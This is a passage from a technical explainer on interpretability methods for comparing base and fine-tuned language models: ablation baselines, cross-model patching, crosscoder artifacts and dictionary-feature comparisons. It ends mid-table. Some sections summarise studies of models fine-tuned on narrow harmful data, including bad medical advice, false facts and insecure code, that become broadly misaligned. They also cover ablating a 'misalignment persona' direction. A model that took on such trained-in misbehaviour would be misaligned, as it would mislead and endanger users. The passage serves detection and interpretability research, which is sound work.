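Suppose fine-tuning only lowers the component's mean from 2 to 1, leaving the variance and the weight both at 1. The four obvious constants to insert give four different answers.

| Replacement value | Base model | Fine-tune | Fine-tune ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The base model's mean (2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
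| The fine-tune's mean (1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

The fine-tune depends on the component equally, twice as much, half as much or 0.4 times as much.

Replacing a component's output with each model's own mean removes only the variation between prompts, which is the part that carries information about the input. Own means are therefore the best default for comparing how much the models depend on the component. Inserting the base model's mean into the fine-tuned model removes the same variation but also undoes the shift in the mean, which adds (1 − 2)² = 1 to the effect. This extra effect is relevant to what the fine-tuning did, but it should be reported separately.

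Adding 1 to the component in the fine-tune on every prompt gives that number more directly. This restores the old mean and leaves the variation in place. In the linear case, the average squared change in the output is exactly 1. In a real network, the two parts may not sum to the total effect, so it's better to run this experiment than to subtract one ablation effect from the other.

Even then, the shift may not have changed the model's behaviour, because a later bias can cancel it, as in the earlier example. Comparing the intact models' outputs first can show whether the behaviour changed.

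Each model's own mean should also be computed on the same prompts. People often run a chat model with its chat format and the base model without it. The means can then differ because of the format, even if fine-tuning didn't change the component.

### The constant bias left by narrow fine-tuning

Shifts of this kind are easy to find in models fine-tuned on a narrow topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models, including some trained to believe a false fact or to give bad medical advice. They took the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations at the middle layer and averaged it over 10,000 unrelated texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.

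The averages contained a lot of information about the training topic, even though the texts were unrelated to it. Adding the averages to a model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent that saw these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. The best agent without them, which could send 50 prompts to the models, did so in 39%.

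To find out whether the fine-tuned models use this bias, the experimenters ran both checkpoints on the same text and replaced the fine-tune's activation along the bias direction with the base model's:

h′ = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_fine-tuned

P keeps the part of a vector along the bias direction, and I − P keeps the rest. The paper tests three models, Qwen3 1.7B, a Llama 3.2 model and Gemma 3 1B, averaging over three false-fact fine-tunes of each. The replacement increased the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models. On unrelated text, it reduced the loss in Qwen and Llama, so those models predicted ordinary text better without the bias. The paper interprets the bias as overfitting, because all the training documents share a topic and a model can lower its loss by encoding that topic all the time.

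The effect of ablating this direction therefore changes sign depending on the test text. Averaging over a mixture of the two kinds of text could give almost any result, including zero.

Gemma was the exception, with a slight increase in loss on unrelated text. As a baseline, the experimenters made the same replacement along 64 other directions, each the difference between two of the base model's activations on chat data. These replacements generally had almost no effect, but they had larger effects in Gemma, where their effect on unrelated text was about as large as that of the bias direction. According to the paper, fine-tuning moved Gemma's representations so far that inserting base values along any direction does damage. On the fine-tuning data, the bias direction still had a much larger effect than the baseline.

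These results don't completely isolate the constant part. The experiment inserted the base model's value at each token, not its average value, so it also replaced any variation the fine-tuned model had along that direction.

Own-mean ablation would leave the constant bias in place, while zero ablation or ablation to the base model's mean would remove it. A constant carries no information about the input, so the bias should not count as dependence. But the fine-tuned model does worse on its training topic without the bias, so omitting it from the report would hide a real effect of the training.

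Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the bias, and removing the bias from models trained on such mixtures had smaller effects. In Llama, the mixture also made the model learn the false facts less well. Two fine-tunes on the same topic could therefore differ under base-mean ablation just because one was trained on more unrelated text. The bias seems specific to narrow training, since ordinary chat-tuning left little or no readable trace.

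### Zeroing "reasoning heads"

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, asked whether training a model for mathematical reasoning creates new attention heads. They extracted a circuit from each checkpoint and called a head *emergent* if it appeared in the post-trained model's circuit but not in the original's. They then set the outputs of groups of heads to zero and measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME and AMC) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Zero ablation removes both a head's mean output and its variation across inputs, so the measured effect combines the two.

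The clearest comparison is between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained on a larger model's written reasoning. The "reasoning" heads come from the post-trained model's circuit, and the "base" heads come only from the original model's circuit. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost.

| Model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
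|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | Reasoning | 3.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Distilled | Base | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| Original | Reasoning | 4.3 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Original | Base | 5.0 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 4.3 |

Park and colleagues report that the original model is more sensitive to losing its base heads and that the distilled model shows the reverse. Such a reversal would be valuable because it would hold under any increasing change of scale. But it appears only on AIME 2024. On AMC, the base heads matter more in both models. On GPQA, they matter more only in the distilled model, which is the opposite reversal. On AIME 2025, the intact original model scored only 4.73%, so removing heads could not lower its score by much.

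The differences are also small given the size of the tests. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 3.4 points is about one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3% and lowered the AMC score from 81.9% to 78.3%.

Some of the largest effects are weak evidence of what training added. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions, Park and colleagues zeroed about ten emergent heads, and accuracy on three mathematics tests fell almost to zero. However, the scores without ablation listed beside these results (13.3%, 38.5% and 56.0%) are those of the original model. If the ablation was also run on the original model, that model already depended on the supposedly emergent heads. Accuracy may also have collapsed on every test simply because the model stopped producing usable answers. Zeroing heads from a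 general-knowledge circuit likewise reduced the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores to zero on all four tests.

The way Park and colleagues built the circuits also makes "emergent" a doubtful label. For each model, they used clean prompts containing that model's own style of answer and corrupted prompts containing the other model's. They also dropped connections below a fixed score, so a small increase in score could bring a head into the circuit. A head might therefore be in one circuit and not the other because of the prompts or the cut-off.

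#### Why mean ablation didn't separate the groups

Park and colleagues also tried mean ablation in a small pilot on the distilled model. On AMC, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50% whether they replaced five reasoning heads or five base heads with their means. With zero ablation, accuracy was 59.0% without the reasoning heads and 53.0% without the base heads.

They prefer zero ablation for two reasons. Mathematics problems vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that a suitable average is hard to build. They also wanted to know what happens when the heads are completely off, and mean ablation leaves part of the heads' output in place.

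Both reasons are fair, but separating two groups doesn't make a method more accurate. If the groups differ mainly in their average outputs, zero ablation will separate them even if the model relies equally on the information each group carries. Noise could also explain the contrast. The intact distilled model scored 66.2% in the main experiment and about 60% in the pilot, a difference as large as the gap between the two groups under zero ablation.

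Their appendix therefore treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal", and leaves resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation to future work. The pilot supports this narrower claim, but the main text goes further and calls the ablations strong causal evidence that the heads are a critical part of newly acquired circuits.

### Chat-only latents that the base model also had

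Magnitudes that don't come from ablations can also mislead. In one well-documented case, researchers used vector length to decide which concepts a model had acquired during chat-tuning.

They used a *crosscoder*, a dictionary fitted to two models at once. Each latent has a single activation f, computed from both models' activations, and two directions: d_base for rebuilding the base model's activation and d_chat for rebuilding the chat model's. If the base model doesn't have the concept, d_base is no use and should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, therefore compared the lengths of the two directions. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the comparison is

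Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

Equal lengths give 0.5, and a base direction of length zero gives 1. Latents above 0.9 count as *chat-only*.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 chat-only latents. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that most of these latents made no sense when judged by what activated them. Most were artefacts of the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse.

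#### How the penalty created them

The original crosscoder minimises its reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which for each latent is proportional to

f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

This can cause two errors. The first is *complete shrinkage*, in which the penalty pushes a short base direction all the way to zero. Suppose f = 1 and the concept's true contribution has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Fitting a direction of length d to a contribution of length a gives a loss of (a − d)² + λd, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is minimized at d = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the fitted lengths are 0.7 for chat and 0 for base. The true lengths would give Δ = 0.85, below the cut-off, but the fitted ones give Δ = 1. The base model's contribution still exists, but the dictionary leaves it in the reconstruction error.

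The second error is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents that look model-specific. This can happen because the penalty is the same either way. If a concept is equally strong in both models, one shared latent with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, and a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together also incur 1 + 1 = 2. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

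#### The test and the fix

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. For each chat-only latent, they find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits a target y over many inputs:

minimise over β: Σ ‖β · f · d_chat − y‖²

They fit β separately for the base and chat models, then divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains almost nothing in the base model. When y is the reconstruction error, a high ratio indicates shrinkage. In the example above, the latent's contribution has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 of it remains in the base error, so the ratio is 0.3. When y is the reconstruction, a high ratio indicates decoupling, because other latents already reconstruct the concept in the base model.

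Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents did not meet both thresholds. Their decoupling ratios overlapped heavily with those of latents classified as shared between the two models.

The fix was to replace the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch and sets the others to zero. It does not directly penalize a direction's length, so it removes the pressure that causes shrinkage. It also discourages splitting, because a split concept uses two of the limited places and a shared one uses only one. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only latents passed both tests, and the length comparison now correlated with the scaling ratios at 0.73 and 0.87.

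Minder and colleagues then checked whether the length comparison could identify the latents that matter for behaviour. They started with the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used KL divergence to measure how close the output came to the chat model's own, and took a closer match to mean that the selected latents mattered more. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap on the first nine scored tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower half closed slightly more of the gap than the upper half.

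Even a valid length comparison can mislead, because activations in Gemma's chat model are longer overall, which moves shared latents above 0.5. The crosscoder also doesn't show whether chat-tuning created a concept or only changed the contexts in which an existing one is active. Dumas and colleagues later favoured training a dictionary directly on the difference between the chat and base activations. That dictionary's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder.

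### Patching activations between checkpoints

The test that exposed the L1 crosscoder is a form of *cross-model patching*. The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same prompt and replaces a component's value in one with its value from the other. An ablation shows how much each model loses without the component, whereas a cross-model patch shows how much of the *difference* between the models passes through it. *Weight Patching* scales the result by that difference:

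(patched base − base) / (fine-tune − base)

A score of 1 means that substituting the fine-tune's value for this one component closes the whole gap on the chosen measure. Researchers don't need to choose a replacement mean, because the replacement value comes from the other checkpoint on the same prompt.

The effect of a patch depends on whether it goes from the original model into the fine-tuned one or the reverse. Suppose the output is w·h, where h is a component and w is the weight later layers multiply it by, and fine-tuning raises h from 1 to 2 and w from 1 to 3.

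| Run | h | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the fine-tune's h | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tune with the base's h | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fine-tune | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The gap between the base and the fine-tune is 5. Patching the fine-tune's h into the base closes 20% of the gap, but patching the base's h into the fine-tune removes 60%. The component's new value has more effect when the later layers have changed too. Noising and denoising can likewise give different results within one model. *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) recommends patching in both directions for this reason. One patch should suppress the new behaviour and the other should induce it.

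Their own demonstration inserted states in only one direction, from the original model into the fine-tuned one. They fine-tuned a 24-layer Qwen model to give harmful medical advice, then replaced its state after the third-to-last layer with the original model's at every step of generation. On 15 prompts, the answers became more similar to the original model's. But only the last two layers of the fine-tuned model come after that point, so the original model did most of the computation. The result would probably have been the same even if fine-tuning had made its important changes near the start of the network.

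The same problem affects any patch that replaces the whole residual stream, because the stream at each layer contains the effects of every earlier change. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) patches hidden states between a base model and a preference-tuned one, one layer at a time, and interprets the change in the log-probability gap between a good and a bad answer as that layer's causal contribution. If those states are the full stream, the change includes the contributions of all layers up to that point. Comparing the effects at successive layers, or patching only what a layer adds to the stream, better indicates where the difference arises.

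#### Changed activations and changed weights

Even patching a single head can identify the wrong component. Suppose fine-tuning changes only head A, and a later head B copies A's output to the final token. B's activation now differs between the checkpoints, and patching it into the base model may close the whole gap, although B's weights never changed. *Weight Patching*, which was designed for this case, moves a component's weights rather than its activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Here, moving A's weights would close the gap, and moving B's would have no effect.

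Laubrock used both kinds of evidence on the German texts, in two models with a published checkpoint for each stage of post-training. He traced the change to weights in the early layers by combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, then patched activations to find where the change was during processing. From the middle of the network onwards, patching the states at positions *after* the text transferred the change between checkpoints, but patching the states at the text itself did not. A researcher who ablated only late components at the text positions could have concluded that post-training had changed nothing.

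In chat models, averaging an effect over every token of a conversation could dilute a large change at the few tokens that mark its turns. Minder and colleagues gave Gemma's chat model the base model's activations everywhere except at these tokens. This brought the output about as close to the unmodified chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did.

#### When the two checkpoints don't fit together

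A patched run combines two models, so it may have internal states that neither model produces, as with the Gemma fine-tunes that were disrupted by base-model values along any direction. Patching can also show a difference where the models do the same thing. In the earlier example, the fine-tune doubles a head's output and halves the weights that read it, so inserting the base model's value halves the signal that later layers receive. Own-mean ablation would correctly give the same effect in both models.

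The result can also depend on which subspace is patched. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patches a fine-tune's activations into its base model. Patching only a subspace that the paper calls the Fourier plane raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching the directions in which the two models' activations differed most raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tune's performance. The fine-tuning gain evidently passes through the patched layer, but very little of it passes through the Fourier plane. However, patching the directions with the largest differences also changes the activations more, so a fair comparison of the two subspaces needs patches of matched size.

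One useful control replaces activations along unrelated directions, as in the bias experiments, to measure how much damage any hybrid does. Another patches from a second fine-tune that had the same kind of training without the relevant content, such as good medical advice in place of bad. Ciaperoni and colleagues call for placebo controls of this kind to separate the behaviour under study from general drift. If the placebo patch closes as much of the gap as the original patch, the component isn't specific to the behaviour.

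### Ablating one direction in several fine-tunes

When a behaviour appears in several fine-tunes, researchers can look for a single direction behind it and remove that direction from each. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) studies *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. It mainly uses Qwen2.5-32B and extracts a direction from a fine-tune's misaligned answers.

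In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the direction taken from that same model cut misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%. Removing a random direction, matched for its effect on coherence, left the rate near 22%. Removing a direction taken from a model fine-tuned on different harmful data didn't eliminate the behaviour. Removing a direction built without any data from the misaligned models didn't reduce the rate either (27.3%), although adding it had caused misaligned behaviour in other models. So a direction can cause a behaviour in one model even if the same behaviour in another model doesn't depend on it.

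Directions from different fine-tunes overlapped only partly. Drake and Eberstadt measured the overlap by cosine similarity, after rescaling the activations so that a few highly variable directions wouldn't dominate. Repeating the insecure-code training with different random seeds gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. The similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical directions, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs among four kinds of harmful data.

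That overlap affects the size of the ablation effect. Suppose fine-tune B writes a signal along direction u and later layers read it along u, but the researcher removes a direction taken from fine-tune A, whose cosine with u is c. The ablation removes only c² of the signal that those layers read. With a cosine of 0.8, it removes 64%, and with a cosine of 0.3, only 9%. B would appear to depend on the direction much less than A, even if both relied equally on their own versions of it. (The figures from Drake and Eberstadt can't go straight into this formula, because they come from rescaled activations.)

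Drake and Eberstadt also describe an experiment by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who took a direction from one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and ablated it in that model and two sibling fine-tunes. To compare effect sizes across siblings, a researcher should ideally ablate three kinds of direction in every model: the shared direction, the model's own direction, and several random directions with a matched perturbation norm. If the shared direction has a weak effect but the model's own has a strong one, the shared direction is a poor fit for that model. If both have weak effects, the model may depend less on that kind of signal, or it may rarely show the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt ran their ablation on the medical model because the model they had fully fine-tuned on insecure code hardly ever gave misaligned answers, which left almost nothing to reduce.

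A direction that fails its initial checks can serve as another control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests eight models from two families for a direction linked to giving up a correct answer. It ablates the directions that pass, and it also ablates one that failed, to see whether the ablation disturbs behaviour in some general way. Because ablation can change the model's first answer, the paper compares only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without it. This avoids counting lost knowledge as a change in capitulation, but each model's result then covers a different set of questions. To compare a base model with its fine-tune, a researcher could keep only the questions that both models answer correctly with and without the ablation, and report how many are left.

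## Comparing dictionaries of features

A comparison between dictionaries keeps the model fixed, so changed weights can't cause the difference. To ablate a latent at token position t, the researcher subtracts its contribution from the residual stream:

h′ₜ = hₜ − aₜ·d

where aₜ is the latent's activation at that position and d is its direction. Everything else stays in the stream, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The later layers then run on h′ₜ.

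The model determines h, while the dictionary determines a, d and, under the usual protocol, t. Ablating what looks like the same latent in two dictionaries can therefore have different effects, because the ablations may remove different amounts, in different directions or at different tokens.

### Why two dictionaries rarely share a latent

Dictionary training starts from random values, so the latents it produces depend on the random seed. Noël cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their latents.

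Width (the number of latents) and sparsity (how many are active at each token) also change the units. A wider dictionary may *split* one latent into several. Suppose a latent in one dictionary adds a vector of length 4, and a wider dictionary has two latents that each add a vector of length 2 in the same direction. By the quadratic rule for KL divergence, ablating the first latent has four times the effect of ablating either of the other two, although the model uses the same signal in both cases. Ablating the two together would remove the difference.

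One latent may also *absorb* part of another. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may be inactive on "snake" because a separate latent for "snake" includes that information. Ablating the S latent then has no effect at "snake", even if the model uses the first letter there.

In one released dictionary, Noël found that latents with a near-duplicate had slightly larger effects (a rank correlation of 0.22). If splitting only divided effects up, as in these examples, those latents should have had smaller effects.

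### Matching latents by direction

Latent 512 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to latent 512 in another, so researchers match latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. Some accept a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbour. Others pair all the latents to maximize total similarity.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar ablation effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn each patch of an image into a vector. Li trained five dictionaries from different seeds in each of three settings, matched their latents, and ablated each latent and its match separately. If δ is the change in the encoder's output from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

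ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, meaning that the two effects differed by no more than half the size of the first.

Only 12% of matched pairs passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2, where the dictionaries were half as wide. At layer 6, 512 pairs had a cosine above 0.7 both for their directions and for the encoder weights that control when they are active, but 208 of these still failed.

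The same error, calculated at the ablated layer instead of the output, shows why:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two latents' directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Matching latents by direction uses only c. Two latents with identical directions and equal overall activation sizes (c = 1, r = 1) still have an error of 0.4 if ρ is 0.8, because they are active on partly different tokens.

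This calculation can also screen pairs using little compute. At the same cut-off of 0.25, it wrongly predicted the result of the output test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added the rule after seeing the main results, but it also did well on a second sample of latents. It can't completely replace the output test, because one pair had an error of 0.178 at the ablated layer but 0.451 at the output, on images not used to select that pair.

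Feature splitting explained few of the failures. Replacing each match with up to eight latents from the second dictionary raised the number of passes in the best setting only from 1,790 to 1,795. The experiment covers only vision encoders, so the pass rates may differ in language models.

#### Different activations from the same dictionary

Even with one dictionary, the size of an intervention depends on how the researcher calculates the activations. The encoder gives one set, but other sets can reconstruct the stream equally well. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the dictionary and a small group of latents fixed, and recalculated the activations by least squares. They then used each set to patch the group's values from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject,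 or the reverse.

Patches can be made equally strong by giving them the same total norm or the same KL divergence from the unpatched output. On 304 test cases in Llama-3.1-8B, the patches' effects on the preferred verb differed by an average of 0.181 logits with equal norms and 0.021 with equal KL. With equal norms, the new activations failed to switch the verb in 11 of the 175 cases where the encoder's activations had switched it; there were no such failures with equal KL.

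Matching on KL isn't always the better control. In 24 cases with "himself" and "herself", matching the norm separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Matching on KL also makes no sense if KL is the ablation effect being compared, since it would remove the difference the researcher wants to measure.

### How the dictionary determines the token

Suppose we have matched a latent in one dictionary with a latent in another, and ablating either one has the same effect at every token. The usual protocol can still give different results for the two, because it measures each latent only on the tokens where that latent is most active.

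| Token | Activation in dictionary A | Activation in dictionary B | Effect in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| "loan" | 4.8 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

Dictionaries A and B agree on the latent's effect at both "bank" and "loan". But the protocol measures A's latent at "bank", where the effect is 0.9, and B's at "loan", where it is 0.2, so the latent seems to matter more than four times as much in A.

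To find out how often this happens, Noël trained six dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and another six on layer 12 of Gemma-3-1B. All six for a model started from the same random values, so that a given latent had the same starting direction in each. One was the standard version, and the other five each changed one thing:

- two kept their directions close to the starting values, one more strictly than the other
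- one had a learning rate ten times lower
- one had half as many active latents
- one saw the training text in a different order

Only 13.9% of latents in any two of these dictionaries were most active at the same token in Gemma-2-2B, and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. That is still more than chance, since picking randomly among the tokens where each latent was active would have given 3.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

#### Splitting up the variance

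Noël then measured how much this disagreement affects a comparison. The effects vary for four reasons:

- some latents have larger effects than others in every dictionary
- some dictionaries give larger effects for every latent
- the dictionaries disagree about particular latents, which is the *interaction*
- the effect of a single latent in a single dictionary varies from token to token

The interaction between a latent and a dictionary is the latent's effect in that dictionary, minus the latent's average over dictionaries, minus the dictionary's average over latents, plus the overall average. If a second latent in the example above has the opposite pattern, with an effect of 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B, then every average is 0.55 and each interaction is 0.35 or −0.35. All of the variation looks like disagreement between the dictionaries, even though it came entirely from the choice of token.

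Noël measured each latent at up to six tokens, first at those where it was most active in each dictionary and then at a shared set. For the shared set, Noël chose tokens where the latent was active in all six dictionaries and ranked them by the weakest of the six activations. This rule favours tokens on which the dictionaries already agree, so Noël also tried a second rule, which pooled the most active tokens from each dictionary and kept those where the latent was active in all six. The table shows the interaction as a share of the total variance.

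| Model | Own tokens | Shared tokens | Shared tokens, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

The first two columns of numbers cover the same latents, 93 in Gemma-2-2B and 53 in Gemma-3-1B. In Gemma-2-2B, the choice of token accounts for essentially all of the apparent disagreement. The zeros mean the estimate was too small to distinguish from zero. The result for Gemma-3-1B is weaker, because the second rule removes only about half of the interaction and only 36 latents satisfied it.

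In a first draft, Noël measured only at each dictionary's own tokens and wrongly concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent. Noël withdrew that conclusion after measuring at shared tokens.

In that earlier analysis, 67.4% of the variance came from differences between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary. The token's position in the text and the activation's strength explained almost none of this variance. Since nobody knows how to correct for the choice of token, measuring every dictionary at the same tokens is safer.

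#### Released dictionaries and longer texts

Six similar dictionaries trained on 12 million tokens might not be typical, so Noël also checked six from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google trained on billions of tokens. Noël matched latents by direction in each of the 15 possible pairs. Depending on the pair, 30% to 48% of matched latents had the same most active token in both dictionaries. In two pairs that Noël examined more closely, the share was still only 60% and 52% among matched latents with a cosine above 0.9.

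This confirms that dictionaries differ on the token, but it does not show that sharing tokens removes the interaction. Testing that requires dictionaries with the same starting values, and no released collection includes them.

More text makes the disagreement worse, because each latent has more tokens at which it could be most active. Agreement in the six trained dictionaries fell at every step:

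| Sequences of text | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 18.1% | 13.6% |
| 384 | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| 1,536 | 10.0% | 9.4% |

The benefit of sharing tokens also grew with the amount of text. This was partly because more latents qualified for the test, and the new ones were less consistent. On a fixed set of latents in Gemma-2-2B, the benefit stopped growing after 384 sequences. Noël therefore claims only that more text doesn't eliminate the problem.

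#### What the experiment leaves open

Both models belong to the Gemma family, and the experiment covers only ablation, not methods that swap a latent's value between prompts. It also leaves out many latents. Only 55% of the latents tested in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B were active at a common token in all six dictionaries, and the main comparison also required six such tokens.

Before filtering, the interaction was 18.4% in Gemma-2-2B and 24.8% in Gemma-3-1B, so the filter alone removed more than half of it before anyone changed the tokens. Noël argues that the choice of token matters even more for the excluded latents, because those that qualified only with more text showed more disagreement. That is plausible, but if a latent is never active at the same token in two dictionaries, no shared-token test can show whether its effects would agree.

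Averaging over every token where a latent is active doesn't solve the problem either, because latents from different dictionaries are active on different tokens. A researcher can instead ablate each latent throughout the same text and add up the effects over all tokens, including those where the latent is inactive and ablating it does nothing. This total measures how much the latent matters across the text. Comparing effects only at tokens where both latents are active shows whether they do the same thing there. The two results can differ, so both are worth reporting.

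Whichever method researchers use, they should leave out the special token that marks the start of a text. In a released dictionary, the cosine between the residual stream and its reconstruction was 0.44 at this token and about 0.93 elsewhere. The stream's norm is also so large at this token that the token can dominate an average, as in the earlier explained-variance example. A latent could also be most active on this token in one dictionary and on an ordinary word in another.

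### Comparing families of dictionaries

Released dictionaries come in *families* that share a training method. Cho, Wu and colleagues compared three of them in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using latents that respond to a single word. These latents are easier to match because two that respond to the same word clearly correspond.

Cho and colleagues measured *recovery*, the share of latents whose ablation leaves the word's rank among all tokens at no more than twice its original value. Recovery was 96% to 98% with the LlamaScope family, but 62% to 71% with GemmaScope on the Gemma-2 models. They conclude that LlamaScope's latents are locally redundant, while GemmaScope's are not.

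The name "recovery" is misleading, because Cho and colleagues calculate the rank by applying the final matrix to the residual stream at the ablated layer, before any later layer can respond. High recovery therefore means that the rest of the stream already supports the word about as well without the latent, and it isn't evidence of self-repair.

The families were also attached to different models:

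| Model | Family | Recovery | Median change in the word's final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 70.6% | −0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 68.0% | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 62.1% | −0.006 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 90.8% | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 68.4% | −0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 97.7% | −0.374 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 95.5% | −0.003 |

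According to the paper's abstract, the contrast with LlamaScope holds on the same base model, but the full set of experiments used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Recovery also depends on the model, since GemmaScope's is 20 points higher on Gemma-3-1B than on Gemma-2-2B. The choice of measure matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the supposedly redundant latents have the highest recovery but also by far the largest effect on the final logit.

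#### Two comparisons within a model

Comparisons on the same model are better evidence about the dictionaries. Cho and colleagues report two, both about the rule that decides which latents are active. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents at each token, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed number across a whole batch. JumpReLU, which GemmaScope uses, keeps every latent above a learned threshold.

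| Comparison | Matched words | Mean change in rank | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and GemmaScope, two Gemma models | 627 | 278 and 196 | BatchTopK |
| TopK and JumpReLU, layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, equal width | 142 | 200 and 311 | JumpReLU |

Latents that compete for a limited number of places have larger effects in the first comparison and smaller ones in the second. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation rule alone can't explain the differences between families, which leaves the rest of the training method as the likely cause. In the first comparison, the two families differed in effect size even though their recovery was almost the same (67.5% and 65.6%).

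Sparsity complicates this conclusion, because a comparison at a single sparsity could favour either TopK or JumpReLU. With TopK dictionaries on layer 1, the mean fall in the word's logit grew from 0.036 with 100 active latents per token to 0.152 with 25. With JumpReLU, it stayed near 0.04 at every sparsity tested. By this measure, TopK latents have much larger effects than JumpReLU latents when few are active and slightly smaller effects when many are.

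Averaging over words also hides how much the gap between dictionaries varies by word. On layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowers its logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and 2.72 with BatchTopK. The number of later layers an ablation disrupted was roughly the same in both families for 93% of latents for code and mathematics, but for only 29% of those for function words. Comparing the families on technical text alone would therefore overstate their similarity.

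The number of single-word latents is also uncertain. Noël followed the published method on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about four times as much text, and found 41 to 44% as many as Cho and colleagues reported. The cause is unknown. Noël says this is a problem with detecting the latents and does not contest the causal claim, in particular the finding that ablation effects grow with depth.

### What random dictionaries score

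If a dictionary with random parts does as well on a test as a trained one, a good score on that test is little evidence that training found the model's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The first has fixed random directions. The second lets each direction move during training, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or higher. The third has fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. They trained the rest of each dictionary normally.

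The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, a successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
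|---|---|---|---|
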